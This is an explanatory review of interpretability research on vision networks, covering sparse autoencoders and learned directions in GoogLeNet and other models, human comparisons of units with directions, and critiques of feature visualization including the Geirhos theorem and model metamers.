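For example, suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could use one direction per unit, with a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ. It could also use the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5, which gives the same activations with a penalty of 5λ. If the two units often respond together in this proportion, learning the combined direction reduces the penalty.

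Some researchers use a simpler rule in which the autoencoder keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no penalty.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the version with the penalty to GoogLeNet's first five layers. For training data, Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, choosing those with large activations more often because most positions show background and barely activate the network. Each autoencoder trained on about five billion activations. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch with 5×5 filters.

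Olah's group had described the known curve detectors in that branch as covering the full range of orientations, but Gorton's circular plots show gaps between them. Gorton tested the learned directions with artificial curves, a method the Circuits researchers had also used. Some directions behaved much like the known units. Others responded most strongly to curves at orientations in the gaps, so several of the gaps have a new detector.

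GoogLeNet has curve features for these orientations too, but each is spread over several units. Someone who compared only single units might find a curve detector for one of these orientations in AlexNet, find none in GoogLeNet and wrongly conclude that the networks had learned different features.

The autoencoder also separated features that individual units had combined. The Circuits researchers could not classify unit 44 of conv2d1. Gorton's directions split it into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex edge filters. Unit mixed3b:376, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

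The autoencoder split mixed3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, less cleanly. It produced two ordinary curve detectors and another double one. Gorton suspected that the double one was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the double detector's strongest activation fell and those of the two single detectors rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but also shows that the directions depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

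Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. The examples are good evidence that GoogLeNet has interpretable features its units don't show, but they don't establish how many it has.

### Directions in GoogLeNet's later layers

An appendix to Gorton's paper describes autoencoders trained on whole layers, with all four branches together. Many features in mixed3b were spread across branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch misses part of them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, which agrees with what the Circuits researchers had found for units.

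In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on each whole layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 directions per unit and at most 32 active at once. This version of the method reduces the number of dead directions, which almost never become active. In the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, Bozoukov found features for animals that face left or right or appear on one side of the picture. The features in the 5×5 branches of mixed4d and mixed4e were more specific to particular species.

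Bozoukov also traced a circuit through three layers by removing a feature's activation and recording what changed in the next layer. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b fed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which fed features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Mixed units had made this kind of analysis difficult in these layers.

The evidence that these features belong to one branch is weaker. Bozoukov says that units in the 5×5 branch make up about 40 per cent of the norm, or length, of the mixed4c feature. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 units. If a direction had equal weights on all 512, those 64 would account for √(64/512), or 35 per cent, of its length, but only 12.5 per cent of its squared length. The result is therefore striking only if the 40 per cent refers to squared length.

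### Neurons against learned directions

Colin and colleagues asked people to compare units with directions in ResNet50 and VGG16, which was not done in the studies of GoogLeNet. They selected 80 units from each network. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the activations of its whole layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those images.

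They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorization instead of a sparse autoencoder:

A ≈ Z·Dᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

A contains the layer's activations for all the images, D contains the directions, and Z gives the strength of each direction in each image. They preferred this method partly because activations after ReLU can't be negative, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative parts.

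Participants did the same photograph task as in the nine-network experiment. In the second and third experiments, the weakly activating images came from the same or related categories, which made it harder to answer by elimination. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Experiment | Network | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Related categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
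| Related categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions did significantly better every time. They also became easier to understand in deeper layers, while units showed no significant trend. The directions mattered at least as much to the networks' answers as the units did, so their advantage did not come merely from patterns that people recognize easily but the networks ignore.

The comparison between the networks changed as well. VGG16 and ResNet50 were about equal on units, but ResNet50 was 3.6 points ahead on directions, a significant difference. To find out why, the researchers measured how closely the directions line up with single units:

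H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of units in the layer, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. H is 1 for a direction that uses a single unit and 0 for one that uses all units equally. The average H was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50 spreads its features more widely across units, and those features are probably clearer than its single units suggest.

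The difference in H is statistically significant but not large. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread equally over 100 units has an H of 0.40, and one spread over about 86 has an H of 0.45. In both networks, the directions are far from aligning with single units.

The selection method may also have favoured the directions. The researchers derived each one from images that already activated one unit strongly, and kept the pattern that was most often dominant. A typical direction learned from a whole dataset might be less clear. The researchers also suspect that they removed only part of the advantage of answering by elimination.

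The result makes GoogLeNet's small lead in the nine-network experiment even less certain. ResNet50's score rose by 8.9 points when people saw directions instead of units, which is large compared with the differences between networks in that experiment. But GoogLeNet's score might rise too, so a fair comparison would need learned directions for both networks. Colin and colleagues later compared networks this way in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, but they included only vision transformers.

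### Directions shared by several models

Learned directions can also help find features that networks share, because a feature can match even if each network spreads it over different units. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of 6,144 features for three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary classifier). Each model has its own encoder and its own directions, but all three use the same list of how strongly each feature is active.

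At each training step, the program picks one model at random and encodes its activations as a list of strengths Z, keeping only the largest. It then uses Z to reconstruct the activations of all three models for the same images. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z·D⁽ʲ⁾‖

A⁽ʲ⁾ contains model j's activations, and D⁽ʲ⁾ contains its directions. A feature that exists in only one model improves only one of the three reconstructions, so training favours shared features.

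The activations of one model did predict part of the activations of the others. To see how evenly the models used each feature, the researchers calculated

entropy = −(1 / log 3) · Σⱼ pⱼ · log pⱼ

where pⱼ is model j's share of all the times the feature was active. A feature that is equally common in all three models scores 1, and one that occurs equally often in only two scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The results had peaks at 1 and about 0.6. More than 1,000 features were at the higher peak.

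Features can be equally common in all three models and still respond to different things. For the 1,000 most influential features in each model, the researchers also counted how often all three models were active at the same place in the same image. On average, this happened in 34 per cent of the cases where SigLIP was active, 33 per cent for the classifier and 27 per cent for DINOv2. For roughly the first 100 features, the overlap was 50 to 80 per cent.

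Features that were active in all three models at once more often also tended to contribute more to the reconstructions, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation is probably automatic, since a feature that is active more often has more chances to coincide across models and also contributes more. Some features were specific to DINOv2, including lines that converge with distance.

One shared feature appeared to represent curves. Images optimized for it showed curves in all three models, and DINOv2 responded more strongly to larger curves. The feature is relevant to whether transformers have curve detectors like GoogLeNet's, which the matching studies had left open. However, it comes from the models' last layers, whereas GoogLeNet's detectors are in an early layer, and the researchers did not test it with artificial curves. Shared training also doesn't solve the problem of fur and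 dogs, since a single shared feature could predict both.

### Would another run find the same directions?

A trained network's units are fixed, but a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it again on the same network may produce different directions. If it does, a difference between two networks' directions may partly reflect how the autoencoders were trained.

Thasarathan and colleagues found some evidence for this concern. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each model and paired its directions with the shared ones. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine was above 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. Only 38 per cent of the directions matched for the classifier, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP. Random directions never matched. But the separate and shared autoencoders also had different objectives, so these figures don't show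 how much two runs with the same objective would differ.

One option is to use a more stable method. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorization partly because they consider it more stable than sparse autoencoders, whose results are sensitive to their settings. A comparison of average clarity also doesn't need every direction to reappear in each run, as long as the average stays about the same. Such a comparison can help show whether one network is easier to understand than another, but not whether a particular feature exists in both.

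In Thasarathan's experiment, the features that most often occurred in all three models together were more likely than others to have a match in the separate autoencoders. These features may therefore depend less on how the autoencoder was trained.

To check a particular feature, researchers can train several autoencoders and test them on the same images. If several of them produce a curve detector that fills the same gap in GoogLeNet's family of curve detectors, the detector probably reflects something in GoogLeNet. Gorton's work on the double curve unit was a small test of this kind. All three autoencoders produced the two single curves, but the strength of the double curve varied between them.

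## Do the doubts about visualizations raised on GoogLeNet apply to other networks?

Some of the strongest criticism of feature visualization also comes from experiments on GoogLeNet. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that GoogLeNet processes optimized images quite differently from photographs, but they didn't check this on any other network. They also proved a theorem that holds for any architecture, though its relevance to networks trained on photographs is less clear. The broadest evidence from other networks comes from model metamers, a related technique, and suggests that the underlying problem is common.

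### Do optimized images activate the same units as photographs?

If an optimized image explains how GoogLeNet recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do, both in the middle of the network and at the end. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for units in the final layer, because each stands for one known category. They chose ten categories at random and made ten images for each with the 2017 method.

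For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same category (s_same)
- two photographs of different categories (s_diff)
- an optimized image and a photograph of the same category (s_opt)

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations rather than their exact sizes. They then placed the third similarity on a scale set by the other two:

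score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

If s_same is 0.30, s_diff is 0.10 and s_opt is 0.15, the score is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.25. The score would be 1 if the optimized image resembled photographs of its category as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembled them no more than photographs of other categories do.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose in the last third. In those earlier layers, an image optimized to represent a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza was. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

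A low score in the earliest layers would matter little, since an image can show a cat without having the fine texture of a photograph. The middle layers matter more, because *Feature Visualization* describes their units as detecting parts of objects. If the image contains the features by which GoogLeNet recognizes ears and paws in photographs, the ear and paw detectors should respond to it. The researchers conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

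That conclusion goes slightly further than the measurement supports. Photographs of different categories share edges and textures, so activations can have something in common even when the score is 0. The score is also sensitive to noise in layers where the two baselines are close. The researchers left out layers with a gap below 0.01, but with a gap of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in s_opt still moves the score by 0.5. They smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the score for any one layer.

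Where features appear in an image may also affect the comparison, because it covers every position in a layer (802,816 values in GoogLeNet's largest layer). An optimized image with cat faces scattered all over it may activate the right channels at the wrong positions. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from this.

A reviewer asked whether the optimized images failed only because they are so unlike GoogLeNet's training data. The researchers recalculated the baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same categories, and from NINCO, a collection with none of ImageNet's categories. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same category within each collection were still much more alike than optimized images and ImageNet photographs were. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs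 with each other, and comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have been closer to the original test. The researchers also accept that optimized images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

### Would other networks pass the check?

The check covers only the final-layer units of one network, using one visualization method. The researchers also stopped the optimization after 512 steps, a fifth of the number in the 2017 settings. They say other networks might give different results, and they recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the check on that method.

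There is little reason to expect other networks to do better with the 2017 method, because Fel and colleagues found that its images for a vision transformer had too much fine detail.

Görgün and colleagues provide some related evidence from newer networks. When they plotted activations from the second-to-last layer for five dog breeds, photographs formed five separate clusters, while the images from the 2017 method all fell in one spot far from any cluster. They also recorded how often each of five networks put such images in the intended category. The share ranged from 16 per cent for DenseNet121 to 60 per cent for ConvNeXt, even though the program had maximized the score for that category.

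In these networks, the images seem to differ from photographs all the way to the end, whereas GoogLeNet's images were most similar to photographs there. But the plot compresses many dimensions into two, which can distort distances, and the study's settings may not have suited the older methods.

The gap between optimized images and ordinary inputs also appears in very different systems. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a model that predicts brain activity from the features of a video network. An optimized image raised the model's predicted response in a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The exact ratio means little because the only natural references were one photograph and one line drawing.

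Newer methods could pass the check more easily without explaining more, so a failure is more informative than a pass. VITAL would probably do well because it makes its images' activations resemble those of photographs. Natural exemplars pass automatically, since they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer might well think the unit detects cows.

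### What the two extremes leave out

The theorem concerns a more basic limit. Geirhos and colleagues assume that a method works perfectly and finds both the image that activates a unit most and the image that activates it least. They ask whether someone who knows these two images and their activations can predict the unit's response to a new image.

A guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule for using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any pair of images, there is a function with those extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

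Two simple functions show why. Let x be the share of a picture that is covered in fur, from 0 to 1, and suppose that two units respond as follows:

f(x) = x¹⁰

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

| Share of fur, x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units f and g both respond least to a picture with no fur and most to a picture full of fur, so their visualizations would be identical. Yet f hardly responds until fur fills almost the whole picture, while g responds strongly to a small patch. We can't even tell from the visualization whether a picture that is half fur would bring a unit's activation nearer its minimum or its maximum.

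The proof doesn't depend on filters, branches or attention, so it applies to a vision transformer as much as to GoogLeNet. Assuming that the function always rises with its inputs doesn't remove the doubts, as the example shows.

Limiting how fast the function can change helps if the limit is known and strict enough. In the fur example, if the slope can never exceed 1, the function can only get from 0 to 1 in a straight line, so the two extremes determine every value in between. If the limit is 2, the function can stay at 0 until the halfway point and then climb, or climb first and then stay near 1, so we again can't infer anything from the extremes about a picture that is half fur.

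Optimized images helped people more with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one, perhaps partly because the outputs of robust networks tend to change more slowly as the input changes. The theorem does not depend on the architecture itself, but training can affect how much a visualization leaves uncertain.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The theorem guarantees that a misleading function exists, but training may rarely produce one. The theorem does cover networks trained to minimize their error on some dataset, but the misleading function may need a different dataset, so the theorem doesn't take into account that GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were both trained on ImageNet photographs. It also measures the largest error over all possible images, including noise that no camera would record.

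Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result, but argue that their counterexamples are the kind of simple function a network could easily learn. They leave open whether ImageNet or the usual training procedure makes a network more likely to learn functions that people can predict.

Experiments with people suggest that training favours such functions to some extent. In the studies led by Borowski and Zimmermann, people who had seen optimized images chose the more strongly activating photograph more often than chance. Geirhos's group, which shares several members with those studies, sees no contradiction, because a person's way of guessing can happen to work for a particular unit. For every unit where it works, there is another possible function for which it would fail, and the person can't know in advance which of the two the unit computes.

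The mathematics is correct, but people did well on average over randomly chosen units. If their success were luck, failures on other units should have cancelled it out. The units of trained networks therefore seem to behave more predictably than the theorem requires, at least at their extremes. The theorem gives more reason for doubt about less extreme photographs, and the evidence that people struggle with those comes from two ResNets rather than GoogLeNet.

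Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units from the nine-network experiment, they started optimization from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned. People tended to find units easier to understand when the gradient turned less in the first few steps (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and a second measure of straightness was unrelated to ease of understanding. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it again covers only GoogLeNet.

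Researchers also rarely have to rely on optimized images alone. *Feature Visualization* itself warned in 2017 that the method alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Natural exemplars help, but the theorem still applies to them, since two functions can share their ten highest points and differ elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues add that photographs chosen for exceeding an activation threshold tend to have activations just above it, so a small change in the threshold can change what a feature appears to mean. They support this with mathematics and a two-dimensional toy example.

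Unlike optimized images, a network's weights together fully determine what it computes. The theorem therefore does little to undermine the work on GoogLeNet's curve detectors, which relied on the weights as well as on images. It matters more for networks that researchers know only through optimized images and a few exemplars, as is usual outside GoogLeNet. All of this assumes the network was trained in the ordinary way, since someone who can alter a model can also alter its visualizations.

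### Images that a network cannot tell from a photograph

A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a particular photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to find out which differences between images a network ignores. Their program starts from noise and changes the image to minimize

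‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of all the layer's activations for the photograph and A′ is the list for the artificial image. If the two lists match, everything the network computes afterwards matches too, including its answer.

The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs and asked people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They tested five standard networks and later five more trained on larger datasets. The networks included AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). People recognized metamers from early layers well, but they did little better than guessing on those from the last layers of all ten networks. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise.

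This differs from feature visualization because the program matches a whole layer instead of maximizing one unit, and because the main experiments used no regularizer. The results show that many networks respond to some noise-like images almost exactly as they respond to photographs, which means the regularizer plays a large part in what a viewer sees. Because of these differences, the results don't show that finished visualizations are useless. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness regularizer for AlexNet, people recognized more of the metamers, but still far fewer than natural images.

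Metamers also help interpret the check on GoogLeNet. A metamer matched to a cat photograph in a late layer would score well in that layer, even if people saw only noise. Its activations in earlier layers generally differ from the photograph's. This resembles GoogLeNet's pattern of low scores in earlier layers and higher scores in later ones, so a similar pattern in other networks would not be surprising.

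### Do other networks recognize metamers?

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The 28 other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, other networks tended to best recognize the metamers that people also recognized best.

Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network. This complicates comparisons based on optimized images. Two networks can respond similarly to nearly every photograph but differently to images far from any photograph, which optimization often produces. Networks whose visualizations look different may still use similar features to process photographs.

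Neither training without category labels nor training that made networks rely less on texture solved the problem. Adversarial training helped both people and other networks recognize the metamers, although those from late layers remained harder to recognize than photographs. Robustness alone doesn't explain the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the metamers of the more robust ones were not significantly easier to recognize.

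Architecture also made a difference. The researchers modified AlexNet to smooth its activations before reducing their resolution. This change made metamers from the middle layers much easier to recognize but barely helped in the final layers. Another modified AlexNet was equally robust, but its metamers were less recognizable. The way a network reduces resolution, which also contributes to noisy gradients in feature visualization, evidently affects which images it fails to distinguish.

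The optimizer may account for part of the problem. A photograph always matches its own activations, so an unrecognizable metamer is only one of many images that produce them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) confirms that other networks recognize late-layer metamers of standard networks poorly. But it also describes a gradient-free search that finds images that differ more from the original photograph yet are much easier for other networks to recognize. A network can thus be insensitive to large, meaningful changes as well as to noise, and the search method affects which of these a researcher sees.

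In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), metamers from late layers of single networks were again unrecognizable. Switching between several convolutional networks every few steps, so that one image had to match the photograph in all of them, could produce natural-looking, recognizable images. Requiring a match in every network apparently removes patterns that work in only one network. The same approach might give clearer feature visualizations, but they would show what the networks have in common and could hide a feature or fault found in only one.
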